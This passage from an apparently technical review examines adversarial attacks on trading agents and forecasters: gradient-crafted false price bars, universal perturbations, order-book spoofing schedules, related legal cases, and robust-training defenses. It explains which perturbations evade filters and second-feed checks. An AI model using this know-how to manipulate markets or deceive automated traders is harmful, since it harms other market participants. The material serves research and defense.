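The limit on each FGSM step also failed to limit the total change. In two of the five printed examples of targeted FGSM, MACD changes by 9.3, although the largest single step was 3.0. The six step sizes add up to 9.3, so the attack apparently added each step to the earlier ones instead of starting again from the true values. The untargeted examples show only single steps. This difference may be another reason targeted FGSM changed so many more of the agent's actions.

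### The price and the bar's own movement

Expressing a change as a percentage of the price is easy to understand but doesn't account for how little prices move in a minute. Dividing the change by the true bar's range, its high minus its low, accounts for this. The table shows both measures for five published samples from the stock agent.

| Attack and step | True close, relative to open | Altered close | Largest change, % of price | Largest change, % of range |
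|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 3973 | −0.05% | −0.04% | 0.01 | 20 |
| FGSM, 23283 | +0.07% | +0.01% | 0.06 | 14 |
| FGSM, 894 | −0.35% | −0.25% | 0.10 | 28 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 29779 | +0.04% | +0.03% | 0.05 | 42 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4735 | +0.71% | +0.02% | 0.69 | 97 |

At step 4735, the Carlini-Wagner attack cut a one-minute rise from 0.71 percent to 0.02 percent. On a $200 share, that would reduce a rise of $1.41 to four cents. The change is less than 1 percent of the price, but it removes almost all of the minute's movement, which was the largest from open to close among the twenty bars that Faghan and colleagues print for this agent.

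Measuring changes against the bar's range can also mislead. At step 23283, FGSM changed each price by only 14 percent of the range but shrank the rise from open to close by about 86 percent. If a share's price doesn't move during the minute, the range is zero and the measure is undefined. Using an average range over recent bars would avoid this.

A false close may also be inconsistent with the next bar's opening price. If the share at step 4735 really closed 0.71 percent above its open, the next minute probably opened near that price, well above the false close. The agent can't detect this gap because it receives each bar's prices relative to that bar's own open. The trading program could compare the false close with the next open, but only after the agent has acted on the false bar.

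Exchanges also set a tick, the smallest amount a price can move. At step 3973, the true low and close were both 0.049 percent below the open. If that was one tick, FGSM moved each by a fifth of a tick, to prices at which nobody could have traded. Rounding to the nearest valid price would then restore the true bar. Faghan and colleagues don't mention ticks in their rules for altered bars.

### An hour that no closing price could produce

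The bitcoin agent's three inputs, log return, RSI and MACD, all come from the same closing prices. TensorTrade's *Train and Evaluate using Ray* describes them as calculated fields that the user adds to the source data. A program with the closing prices can therefore recompute all three and compare them with what the agent received.

The untargeted FGSM sample at step 43 fails this test:

| | True | Altered | If only the latest close had risen |
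|---|---|---|---|
| Log return | 0.0014 | 0.0228 | 0.0228 |
| MACD | −21.6 | −24.0 | about −7 |
| RSI | 28.6 | 28.4 | higher than 28.6 |

Raising the log return by 0.0213 means raising the latest close by 2.2 percent, or about $155 at a price of $7,200. With this agent's settings, MACD moves by 0.0951 times the change in the latest close, so it would rise by almost 15, but in the altered observation MACD falls by 2.4.

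RSI would also have to rise, because the extra $155 adds about $7.80 to the average gain over 20 hours and leaves the average loss unchanged. If the average gain had been $4 and the average loss $10, for example, RSI would jump from 29 to 54. Raising only the latest close therefore raises all three inputs, and a program that recomputed them would detect the alteration.

The altered log return may have the wrong sign. MACD fell by 2.42 and RSI by 0.242, so by the same scaling the log return should have changed by 0.0242. Subtracting that from 0.0014 gives −0.0228, but the table shows 0.0228. Two of the other four untargeted FGSM samples show the same pattern. Faghan and colleagues may have forced each altered return to keep its original sign, or their table may contain errors. But even if all three inputs fell, the sizes of the changes would not match, because a price fall that large would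 lower MACD by about 16.

The Carlini-Wagner samples show why a check has to compare sizes as well as directions. At step 83, all three inputs rise, as they should after a price increase. But the rise in the log return corresponds to a price increase of about $72, which would raise MACD by almost 7, not the printed 1.0. For the same increase to raise RSI by only the printed 0.0025, bitcoin's average hourly gain and loss would have to add up to more than $60,000.

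Some samples fail a much simpler check. RSI exceeds its maximum of 100 in three of the ten printed targeted samples, once reaching 100.93.

### Altering the price before the indicators

An attacker who changes the closing price before the trading program computes its indicators passes the consistency test automatically. Luszczynski (2025) built such an attack in *Targeted Manipulation*, though against a forecasting network rather than a DQN. The network forecasts daily stock prices 20 days ahead from the previous 100 days of prices, along with returns, moving averages and other quantities computed from the price.

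In each round, the attack recomputes these quantities from the altered prices and follows the gradient back through them to the prices. It then moves every price by a small step and keeps the total change within a limit. The aim is to change the slope of the forecast, and Luszczynski reports that the attacks could double it. The accuracy of a neural network trained to tell real inputs from altered ones also fell to 57 percent under the attacks. Its specificity, which here presumably means the share of altered inputs it caught, fell to 28 percent.

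An attacker who altered only the latest closing price could choose one number each hour against the bitcoin agent, instead of three. That would rule out many combinations of inputs, but it might not weaken the attack, because changing the close by 3 percent would move MACD by about 20, far more than the largest FGSM step. Faghan and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Changing US stock prices by 0.02 percent

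Nehemya and colleagues attacked three networks that predict whether a stock will rise or fall over the next five minutes. A separate rule, not a DQN, turns each prediction into a trade. The networks take as input 17 features computed from 25 one-minute bars of S&P 500 stocks. Without an attack, they predicted the direction correctly about two thirds of the time.

The attack uses a universal perturbation, a set of small price changes computed in advance and added to later data. The algorithm that computes it starts with no change and goes through batches of old price windows. If the network predicts a rise for too few windows in a batch, the algorithm searches for the smallest further change that would produce enough such predictions. It adds that change, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the permitted size. Nehemya and colleagues computed their perturbations from 120 windows on three trading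 days in January 2018 and tested them on the following six weeks.

Half of the test windows came before real rises, so the networks probably predicted a rise about half the time without any attack. Adversarial changes averaging 0.02 percent of the price made the networks predict a rise in more than 92 percent of test windows, averaged over five stocks. Random changes of the same size shifted the rate of predicted rises by no more than 2 percentage points on average.

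A second test, on five stocks in each of three price groups, shows how many predictions changed:

| Average stock price | Average change | Rise predicted under attack | Predictions changed by attack | Predictions changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| $545 | $0.152 | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $141 | $0.036 | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The last two columns, which Nehemya and colleagues describe as misclassified inputs, must count changed predictions, because the figures for random noise are well below the networks' ordinary error rate of about a third. Random noise changed about one prediction in six, but the overall rate barely moved because roughly as many went up as down. The attack changed about two and a half times as many predictions and pushed nearly all of them towards a rise.

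A perturbation of 0.02 percent is also not especially small compared with a stock's movement in a minute. If a stock typically moves 1 percent in a 390-minute session and its minute-to-minute moves are independent, it typically moves about 1/√390, or 0.05 percent, in a minute. The perturbation would be two fifths of that.

Perturbations computed for one network also worked on the other two, producing the desired prediction in 93 to 95 percent of windows for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to shared preprocessing, since the same code computed the features for all three networks. The attacker didn't need to know the network's design, but the result may not extend to a bot that computes different features. The attack generally weakened over the six weeks and was least effective in the fifth, when the market fell sharply several times.

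### The number of steps altered

A perturbation that covers a whole window is hard to apply to a continuous stream of prices. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that successive windows overlap, so attacks computed separately for each window may assign different values to the same moment. If a bot reads a new 25-minute window every minute, the newest bar in one window is the second newest in the next. The universal perturbation would then change that bar by a different amount, but the bot has already received a price for it.

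Nehemya and colleagues drew their test windows at random, so they didn't have to resolve such conflicts. Their success rate applies to separate predictions and might be lower for a bot that makes one every minute. Su and colleagues avoided the conflicts by combining the gradients from every window that contains a given moment and choosing one change for that moment. Under this restriction, their method did more damage than earlier ones to four forecasting models on three datasets.

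Faghan and colleagues largely avoid the problem by altering only the newest bar and keeping the change if the attack succeeds. When they attacked the stock agent in 1 percent of minutes, untargeted FGSM left 280 false bars among 31,779. But each false bar stayed in the window for ten decisions, so about 8 percent of the agent's observations contained at least one false bar. Counting altered bars understates how often the agent acts on false data.

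According to Zeng and colleagues, attacks on price series spread small changes over many time steps, while attacks on transaction records can succeed by changing a few records. An attacker can also try to alter fewer steps of a price series. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Management Strategy* (IEEE Access, 2021), Chen, Chen and colleagues try to do this while keeping each change imperceptible.

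The target is a reinforcement-learning agent that divides money among several assets, whereas the DQN agents choose from a list of actions. Its inputs are price history, the best bid (the highest price a buyer offers) and the best ask (the lowest price a seller accepts). The attacker is also an agent, and it learns when to alter the data and by how much.

Chen and colleagues report that their attacks were over 30 percent more effective at reducing the portfolio's accumulated value than FGSM and a multi-step version of it. This figure compares the attacks with each other, not the portfolio's value before and after an attack. The result suggests that Faghan and colleagues, who chose the moments of attack at random, may have underestimated what an attacker could do with the same number of false bars, though a DQN agent might respond differently.

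### What a person, a filter and a second feed would catch

A person looking at a price chart would probably miss changes of a few cents, including those made by Nehemya and colleagues and most of the FGSM changes to the stock agent's bars. The flattened bar at step 4735 would look like an ordinary quiet minute until the next bar opened much higher. Someone who reads the agent's inputs could spot the bitcoin samples more easily, because an RSI above 100 is impossible and a 2.3 percent rise should appear on the price chart. But the owner of an automated agent is unlikely to check its inputs every hour, let alone every minute.

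Nehemya and colleagues say that some trading systems filter out abnormal price changes. Such a filter would probably accept the flattened bar, because the attack removed the kind of large movement that the filter detects, and would be more likely to reject the true bar. Recomputing the indicators would catch the bitcoin samples, and checking ticks might catch some of the stock samples. Neither check would stop an attacker who changes the price itself by whole ticks. To catch that attack, a filter would have to detect prices that are unusual but possible, and even the detectors that Nehemya and colleagues trained on their own perturbation did this poorly.

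A trading program can check its prices against a second data feed without judging which prices are normal. Two honest feeds for the same US share should report nearly the same bar, so a difference of 0.69 percent, or a bar that arrived a minute late on only one feed, would be easy to notice. But Nehemya and colleagues note that technical faults and time differences between brokers also cause mismatches, so the program has to tolerate small ones. A change of 0.02 percent could fall within that tolerance, especially in crypto markets, where exchanges quote slightly different prices.

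Repeating a small change makes it easier to detect. Suppose the ordinary differences between two feeds' minute-by-minute prices average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 percent, and an attacker raises every price on one feed by 0.02 percent. The change is too small to look suspicious in any single minute. But after 56 minutes the average difference is about three standard errors from zero, provided the ordinary differences are independent. An attacker who altered only a few bars, or raised some prices and lowered others, would avoid this test.

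A second feed gives no protection if malicious software on the trader's computer alters both feeds. It also fails if the attacker places real orders, because every unaltered feed reports the effects of those orders.

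## Attacks made by placing orders in the market

Anyone with an account at an exchange can change its limit order book by placing an order. The exchange then sends the changed book to every trader, including any agent that reads it. The data is accurate, even though the trader who placed the order may not want it filled. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the feed, but a real order ties up money, and another trader may fill it.

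Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested such attacks on networks that predict prices in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021). Ataiefard and Hemmati tested them on actor-critic trading agents. Neither study tested them on a DQN agent.

### What an order changes in the agent's input

EarnHFT and MacroHFT, two DQN-based systems, take order book data directly as input. Suppose a book contains buy orders for 50 coins and sell orders for 50. The imbalance, (sell − buy)/(sell + buy), is 0. If someone adds a buy order for another 50 coins, the imbalance becomes (50 − 100)/150, or −0.33. An agent may treat this as a sign that the price will rise, even though nobody has traded.

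Faghan and colleagues attacked two agents whose only inputs are bars or indicators computed from closing prices. Unfilled orders don't change these inputs. To produce a false close, an attacker has to trade at that price or induce others to do so. If three coins are for sale at 100, 101 and 103, an attacker who buys all three moves the last trade to 103 but loses 4 plus commissions once the price returns to 100. In a deep order book, the same price change would require far more money.

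### Capital, unwanted fills and other traders

An attacker needs enough cash or shares to back the orders, but gets this capital back after cancelling them. The attacker can lose money if another trader fills an order before it is cancelled. For example, if someone fills a buy order for $100,000 and the price then falls by 0.2 percent, the attacker loses $200 plus fees.

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) describes large deceptive orders at the best price as extremely risky, because any program with a large trade to complete might trade against them. Orders further from the best price are safer, but whether they influence an agent depends on how much of the order book it reads.

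Other traders also see the orders and may follow the false signal, which strengthens it, or trade against it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulates such reactions in a market of 1,000 traders who act on private valuations and ten high-frequency traders who predict prices from the order book. It compares 200 ordinary market days with 960 days on which another trader places deceptive orders. The deception was profitable and harmed the high-frequency traders. Larger orders did more harm, but only up to a limit. All ten high-frequency traders followed fixed rules, so the experiment shows that relying on the order book creates a risk even without a neural network.

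As with false prices, the attacker profits only by gaining from the victim's resulting trades, for example by taking the other side of them.

### Price predictors on Nasdaq order books

Goldblum and colleagues used order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Every hundredth of a second, they reduced the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices to a size-weighted average,

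SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the number of shares in the book at price pᵢ. Each model reads one minute of these averages, 6,000 numbers in all, and predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

An order can move this average without a trade. If buyers bid for 1,000 shares at $8.99 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.01, the average is $9.00. An offer of another 200 shares at $9.10 raises it to about $9.01, although traders would usually read extra sell orders as a sign that the price will fall. The average therefore differs from a price at which anyone can trade. Goldblum and colleagues did not test whether trading on the predictions would earn money.

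Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear model, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, a standard neural network) and an LSTM (a network designed for sequences) for each stock. The models were right 34 to 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The advantage is small, but they note that profitable price predictors typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

The attacker knows the model and uses its gradient to choose how many shares to add at each of the 20 prices. The orders can only add whole shares to the book, worth at most $100,000 in total. In the simulation, an order stays in the book until a trade occurs at its price in the historical data, and then counts as filled. The table gives accuracy in percent, its change in percentage points, and the average capital needed for the successful attacks.

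| Stock and model | Accuracy | Change with random orders | Change under attack | Capital for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7 | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, MLP | 36.6 | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4 | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4 | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, MLP | 36.9 | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7 | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
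| Nvidia, linear | 34.2 | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, MLP | 35.7 | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1 | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

The attack on Ford's MLP reversed about 80 percent of its correct predictions with orders that made up 0.4 percent of the shares in the book. The random orders, worth more than $2 million in every test, did far less damage, so the attack succeeded because of the choice of orders, not their volume.

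The models were only slightly better than guessing, and random orders eliminated this advantage for the MLP for Ford and the LSTM for General Electric. Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that random orders barely affect the models. A firm that relied on these two models would have noticed the difference, although few traders would place $2 million of random orders in a minute.

Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. The average attack on the MLP involved about 2,700 Ford shares but only 275 Nvidia shares. Because orders must be for whole shares, the attacker could make only coarse changes to Nvidia's average, and rounding spoiled many of the changes computed from the gradient. Bitcoin probably wouldn't have this protection, since exchanges accept orders for tiny fractions of a coin.

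According to Goldblum and colleagues, the average attack cost less than $1 before fees. The cost was low because few orders were filled within the minute, and the price afterwards was about as likely to rise as to fall. The estimate also relies on recorded data, in which other traders can't react. In a live market, they might trade against a large order or withdraw their own orders in response.

### Orders planned in advance

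Goldblum and colleagues describe this first attack as unrealistic because it assumes that the attacker knows what the price will do next, sees the whole minute of market data before placing the first order, and has a copy of the victim's network. They therefore also computed universal perturbations, which here are fixed schedules of orders, each designed to produce one particular prediction, such as a fall in price.

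They computed one schedule on Ford's linear model and another on its MLP, then applied both to all three Ford models. The table shows how often each schedule produced the desired prediction.

| Victim | Schedule from linear model | Schedule from MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The added orders made up about 1 percent of the shares in the book. The LSTM had resisted the first attack best but was the easiest to fool with these schedules. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its gradients were a poor guide for the first attack. A model that withstands a gradient attack may therefore still be vulnerable to orders computed using another model.

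The percentages cover only inputs that the model had classified correctly and whose correct class was not the attacker's target. With three roughly equal classes and an accuracy of about 36 percent, these are perhaps a quarter of all inputs. A rate of 40 percent therefore means that the schedule changed a correct prediction to the attacker's target in about a tenth of all minutes. Goldblum and colleagues report no comparison with random orders in this test, so some of these changes might have occurred anyway.

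This test is the more realistic of the two because the attacker doesn't need to know the future or the victim's weights. But changing a prediction may not change a trade, since a trading system might ignore weak predictions or combine them with other information. The study doesn't include such a system.

### An adversary in a simulated market

Ataiefard and Hemmati let their attacker trade in ABIDES, a simulator in which other programmed traders respond to each order. These include traders that follow recent price movements, traders that act at random and a market maker. Each run covers one trading day, from 9:30 to 16:00, and the victim and the attacker read the order book every 20 milliseconds.

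The three victims are a simple actor-critic agent, an ensemble that switches between three actor-critic algorithms, and a confidential agent from an industrial partner. They read the ten best prices on each side of the order book, the number of shares at each price, RSI, MACD and their own holdings. The attacker is also a learning agent and starts with the same budget as its victim. For each victim, Ataiefard and Hemmati ran three market configurations over 50 days each, with and without the attacker. The table gives the range of the averages.

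| Victim | Reduction in victim's return | Attacker's portfolio loss | Share of victim's losses from direct trades with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 83–95% | 14–20% | 12–18% |
| Ensemble | 74–75% | 21–29% | 14–15% |
| Industrial agent | 64–71% | 38–43% | 10–14% |

The abstract gives higher figures for lost profit: 139.4 percent for the simple agent, 93.7 percent for the ensemble and 85.5 percent for the industrial agent. These figures average the percentage change at each step, so very small returns can distort them. For example, a step that would have earned one cent but loses nine cents under attack counts as a 1,000 percent reduction. The daily figures in the table describe the damage better.

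The reductions in return that Ataiefard and Hemmati list don't fit well with the rewards they report. The simple agent's reward at each step is the change in its portfolio's value, so a day's rewards should add up to its profit or loss. In one configuration its average reward fell from 0.541 to −0.484, which implies that it lost money. Yet the largest reduction in return they list for that configuration is 88.3 percent, which would leave it with a profit. They don't explain the discrepancy.

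### Whether the attack was cheap

Ataiefard and Hemmati claim that the attacker used a much smaller percentage of its budget than the victims lost. For the simple agent, the attacker used 16.66 percent and the victim lost 87.94 percent on average. They describe this as 427.77 percent less, but a decrease cannot exceed 100 percent. They divided 87.94 by 16.66 and subtracted 1, which shows how much larger the victim's percentage was.

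The two percentages also seem to measure different things. The victim's loss is a share of the profit it would have made without the attack, while the attacker's is described as a share of its starting budget. If both start with $100,000 and the simple agent would have earned 5 percent in a day, losing 87.94 percent of that profit costs it about $4,400, but the attacker loses about $16,700. The attacker would lose less money than its victim only if, without the attack, the simple agent would have earned more than 19 percent in a single day, or the industrial agent about 60 percent.

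On this reading, the attack probably cost the attacker much more than it cost the victim. A competitor might accept such a loss to drive another firm out of a market, but an attacker seeking profit would not.

### Misled decisions or worse prices

The attacker's training reward is

R = (B + P − P̂) × α + |π(a|S) − π(â|Ŝ)|.

B is the attacker's cash, P and P̂ are the values of its portfolio before and after its action, and α is a scaling factor. The second term is the shift in the victim's action probability, which public trades don't reveal. An attacker might be able to train against a copy of the victim and then attack using only public data, but Ataiefard and Hemmati did not test this.

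They found that the attacker shifted these probabilities by an average of 16 to 47 percent of their original size, but they don't report how many actions changed. If the probability of buying falls from 0.60 to 0.50, for example, it has changed by 17 percent, but buying may still be the most likely action.

Only 10 to 18 percent of the victims' losses came from direct trades with the attacker. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude from this that the attacker caused losses mainly by creating unfamiliar order books that misled the victims. Another explanation is that the attacker's trades moved prices, so the victims got worse prices for the same decisions. An experiment could separate the two effects by recording a victim's orders on a day without the attack and submitting them unchanged in the attacked market. Any remaining loss would come from worse prices.

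The study also has no control in which a random trader places as many orders as the attacker. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, show how much ordinary trading can harm an agent. They trained a market maker with PPO, and its Sharpe ratio averaged 129 in a simulated market. Then they added a program that carried out a large order in small pieces at regular intervals, trading about 1.8 times as much as the rest of the market. The ratio fell to −96 when the program was buying and −92 when it was selling.

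That program was not designed to mislead anyone. When its trades made up only about 5 percent of volume, the market maker's ratio was still positive, though much lower than before. An attacker that trades heavily might therefore cause severe losses without learning anything about its victim. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) compares market conditions set by an adversary with conditions drawn at random, but its adversary places no orders.

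### The missing test on a DQN agent

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an order-based attack on a DQN trading agent. The closest evidence comes from Moret and Lillo's DQN market maker, which had trouble with one-sided order flow, but nobody had chosen those orders to deceive the agent.

The success rates reported by Faghan and colleagues don't show whether placing orders would work against a DQN agent, because their attacker could set three input values almost freely. Someone who places orders can only add to the book and has to accept how others respond. A DQN agent that takes the order book as input might still change its action after a small shift in order imbalance, particularly if two actions have nearly equal Q-values. Researchers could test this by training such an agent in a simulator where other traders react to orders, and giving the attacker only public data. They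 would need to report both sides' losses in dollars and compare the attacker with a random trader that places the same volume of orders.

### Spoofing and the law

Traders used false orders to mislead each other long before anyone computed such orders with gradients. In this practice, called spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to feign supply or demand. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing orders as hand-made adversarial perturbations, and their own algorithm produced patterns that resemble spoofing. They suggest that computed orders may be harder for regulators to detect, but they did not test this on a surveillance system.

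The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a ban on spoofing to the United States' law on commodities and futures. Authorities pursue spoofing in stocks mainly under more general rules against manipulation. According to *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024), the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, in 2010 fined nine traders at Trillium Brokerage Services for spoofing. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, prohibits misleading orders.

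Crypto markets have had weaker rules. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has banned manipulation of crypto-asset markets since the end of 2024. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank ban covers bitcoin futures on regulated exchanges, but direct trading in coins has long had less federal oversight. Fabre and Challet say centralized crypto exchanges lack market surveillance and strong regulation, and they think it reasonable to assume that spoofing is much more common there than in regulated stock markets.

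Fabre and Challet also estimated how many orders could be used for spoofing. They trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict how each new order would affect the price over the next second. They used these predictions to calculate whether a spoofer could expect to gain from the order, and found that 31 percent of large orders "could spoof the market". That figure may include honest orders, because an honest trader's large order can move the price in the same way and the data don't show what the trader intended.

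The law can treat trading practices differently even when they affect other traders in similar ways. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) model spoofing and also pinging, in which a trader sends small orders to discover larger hidden ones. They model both as forms of the same basic manipulation but note that the law treats them differently.

Ataiefard and Hemmati write that an adversary can legally act as a trader while manipulating the market. That claim is doubtful, at least in Europe, where even completed trades can count as manipulation.

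### The traders who exploited Timber Hill's robot

Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, ruled in the case of two day traders who had found a weakness in a broker's trading program. The broker was Timber Hill, a unit of Interactive Brokers according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. Its program continually offered to buy and sell several rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. After every trade, however small, the program moved both prices.

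The two men, who didn't know each other, each noticed this. They bought a fairly large number of shares from the program, made a series of small purchases to push its prices up, and then sold the shares back to it at the higher price. They also did the reverse, starting with a sale. Between November 2007 and March 2008 they did this 72 times and made about 400,000 kroner before brokerage fees. Their average gain was around 5,500 kroner (roughly $1,000 at the time), though some attempts lost money.

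The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, and in March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. In 2010 a district court gave the men suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to surrender 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges thought the trades fell within the wording of the Norwegian ban on market manipulation, which implemented a 2003 EU directive. The trades were real, but they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. But the majority found, with some doubt, that the men should not be punished. They had traded openly and on a small scale, had done little harm to the wider market, and had exposed an inefficiency that Timber Hill then corrected. Experts had also testified that market participants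 generally accepted such conduct.

The minority replied that the men had created artificial prices solely to profit from them, and had continued for months instead of reporting the flaw to the regulator. Because the vote was narrow, anyone who tries something similar, especially with larger sums, can't count on the same outcome. The EU has also replaced the directive the decision was based on.

Norway's Supreme Court also cites a 2011 EU ruling that is relevant to fast trading programs. The EU Court of Justice held that an artificial price doesn't have to last for any particular time to count as manipulation. The trader in that case had pushed a share's price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares, and the price soon settled at €80.15.

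Timber Hill's program followed fixed rules rather than learning, but a DQN agent with fixed weights would also respond the same way to the same input. Its owner might take months to notice that someone was exploiting this. The Norwegian traders needed only to see how the program reacted in shares that few others traded, without gradients or a copy of the program.

A learning agent could also discover such a weakness without being told to look for it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which large trades move the price less per share than small ones do. Timber Hill's program was an extreme case because it moved its prices by the same amount for trades of any size. The researchers trained an agent with DDPG, an actor-critic method, to maximize its cash while starting and ending with no shares. The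 agent learned to profit purely from the price changes its own trades caused when the price fluctuated moderately, but neither it nor a conventional statistical method could find a profitable strategy when the price fluctuated strongly.

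## Defenses and what they cost

Researchers use "robust" to describe a trading agent that keeps choosing the same action when someone falsifies its data, and also one that keeps earning acceptable returns when the market changes. These aims can conflict, because an agent that has learned to ignore a false rise of eleven cents will also ignore a real one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formally distinguish changes to what an agent observes from changes to how its environment behaves. In their model, which suits a falsified data feed, an adversary replaces the true state with a nearby one before the agent sees it, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state. In the older theory of robust Markov decision processes, which suits a changing market, the agent sees the true state,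 and the adversary chooses, within limits, how likely each next state is.

### A penalty for actions that an attacker could change

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual DQN training. For each state s in a training batch, the program finds the action a* with the highest Q-value. It then searches the set B(s), which contains every observation within ε of s, for the one that gives a rival action the greatest lead over a*. The penalty is the sum over the batch of

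max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where the inner maximum runs over all observations ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a*, and c is a small positive constant. The penalty grows when some observation within ε makes a rival score higher than the original choice. It stops falling once a* leads by at least c even in the worst case.

In the invented example of the altered bar, the agent's choice led by 0.004 and the three slopes added up to 8. With ε at 0.001, an attacker can lower that lead by 0.008, so the rival is then 0.004 ahead and the state adds 0.004 to the penalty. If c is 0.002, training can remove the problem by widening the lead to 0.010 or by reducing the slopes to a total of 2. The penalty protects whichever action the agent currently prefers, even if that action is bad. The constant c must suit the size of the rewards, since a lead of 0.002 would be negligible for an agent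 whose rewards run into the millions.

Finding the worst observation is the difficult step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it by taking several small steps along the gradient while staying inside B(s), but it may miss the worst case. A convex relaxation instead encloses the network's outputs between simpler bounds, which gives an upper bound on the rival's lead. If this upper bound is zero or less for every rival, no change within ε can alter the action, and the action is certified. The upper bound may be higher than the largest lead actually possible, so an uncertified action is not necessarily vulnerable.

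Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. The table gives average scores for three of the games, without and with a ten-step PGD attack.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| DQN trained with half its frames attacked | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| Penalty, PGD search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
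| Penalty, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Merely attacking the agent during training lowered its ordinary scores and gave it no protection. The penalty with convex relaxation protected it almost completely, but lowered its ordinary score by 12 percent in Freeway and 6 percent in BankHeist, with no loss in Pong. In the fourth game, RoadRunner, the agent trained with the penalty scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, although only 47.5 percent of its actions had a certificate.

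The theory behind the method guarantees much less. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack's damage is at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the agent's action probabilities. For a greedy DQN agent, that change is 1 if the attack can alter the action in even one state, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward. No attack could lower the agent's discounted return by more than 200 times that reward, so the guarantee is useless whenever the change is 1.

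### Why the penalty may cost more in trading

Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem with three states to illustrate how robustness can reduce what an agent earns when there is no attack. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of any other. The best ordinary agent earns 100 without an attack and nothing under attack, while an agent that ignores its observations and acts at random earns 50 in both cases. Ignoring observations fully protects an agent against false data, but a trading agent needs market data to be useful.

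Less extreme protection has the same problem. If an agent buys after one bar and waits after another, its choice must switch somewhere between them, and an attacker can change the trade whenever the true bar lies within ε of a switching point. In Pong, training apparently placed the switching points away from the screens that occur in actual games. Prices can take almost any value, so some bars will probably always lie close to a switching point.

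The largest ε in Faghan and colleagues' FGSM attacks on the stock agent was 0.1 percent of the price, about twice a stock's typical one-minute move. An agent trained to keep the same action across that range would ignore most one-minute price moves. It would have to trade on the older bars in its window, which an attacker could have altered when they were new, so the training would need to cover all ten bars.

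Trading profits are also thin. Suppose an agent gains an average of 0.25 percent per round trip, then pays 0.20 percent in commissions. If the penalty reduced the gain by 12 percent, as it reduced the Freeway score, the gain would fall to 0.22 percent and the profit after commissions would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 percent. The owner would lose 60 percent of the profit even if no one ever attacked the agent.

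The defense may cost a trading agent less, or even benefit it. Price changes over a minute are mostly noise, and an agent that reacts to them less may trade less and pay fewer commissions. Zhang and colleagues found a comparable benefit in a simulated humanoid robot trained with PPO, whose average reward without any attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624 when they added their penalty. A backtest on unseen prices would begin to show whether a trading agent would gain or lose.

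The penalty covers only the changes in B(s). A bar delayed by a minute may lie far outside this set if the price has just jumped. A designer could add the previous minute's observation to the set, but the agent would learn to choose the same action on old data as on new, which amounts to always trading a minute late. The bitcoin agent's three inputs would also need rescaling before a single ε could suit them all. Zhang and colleagues do this in their robot tasks by dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

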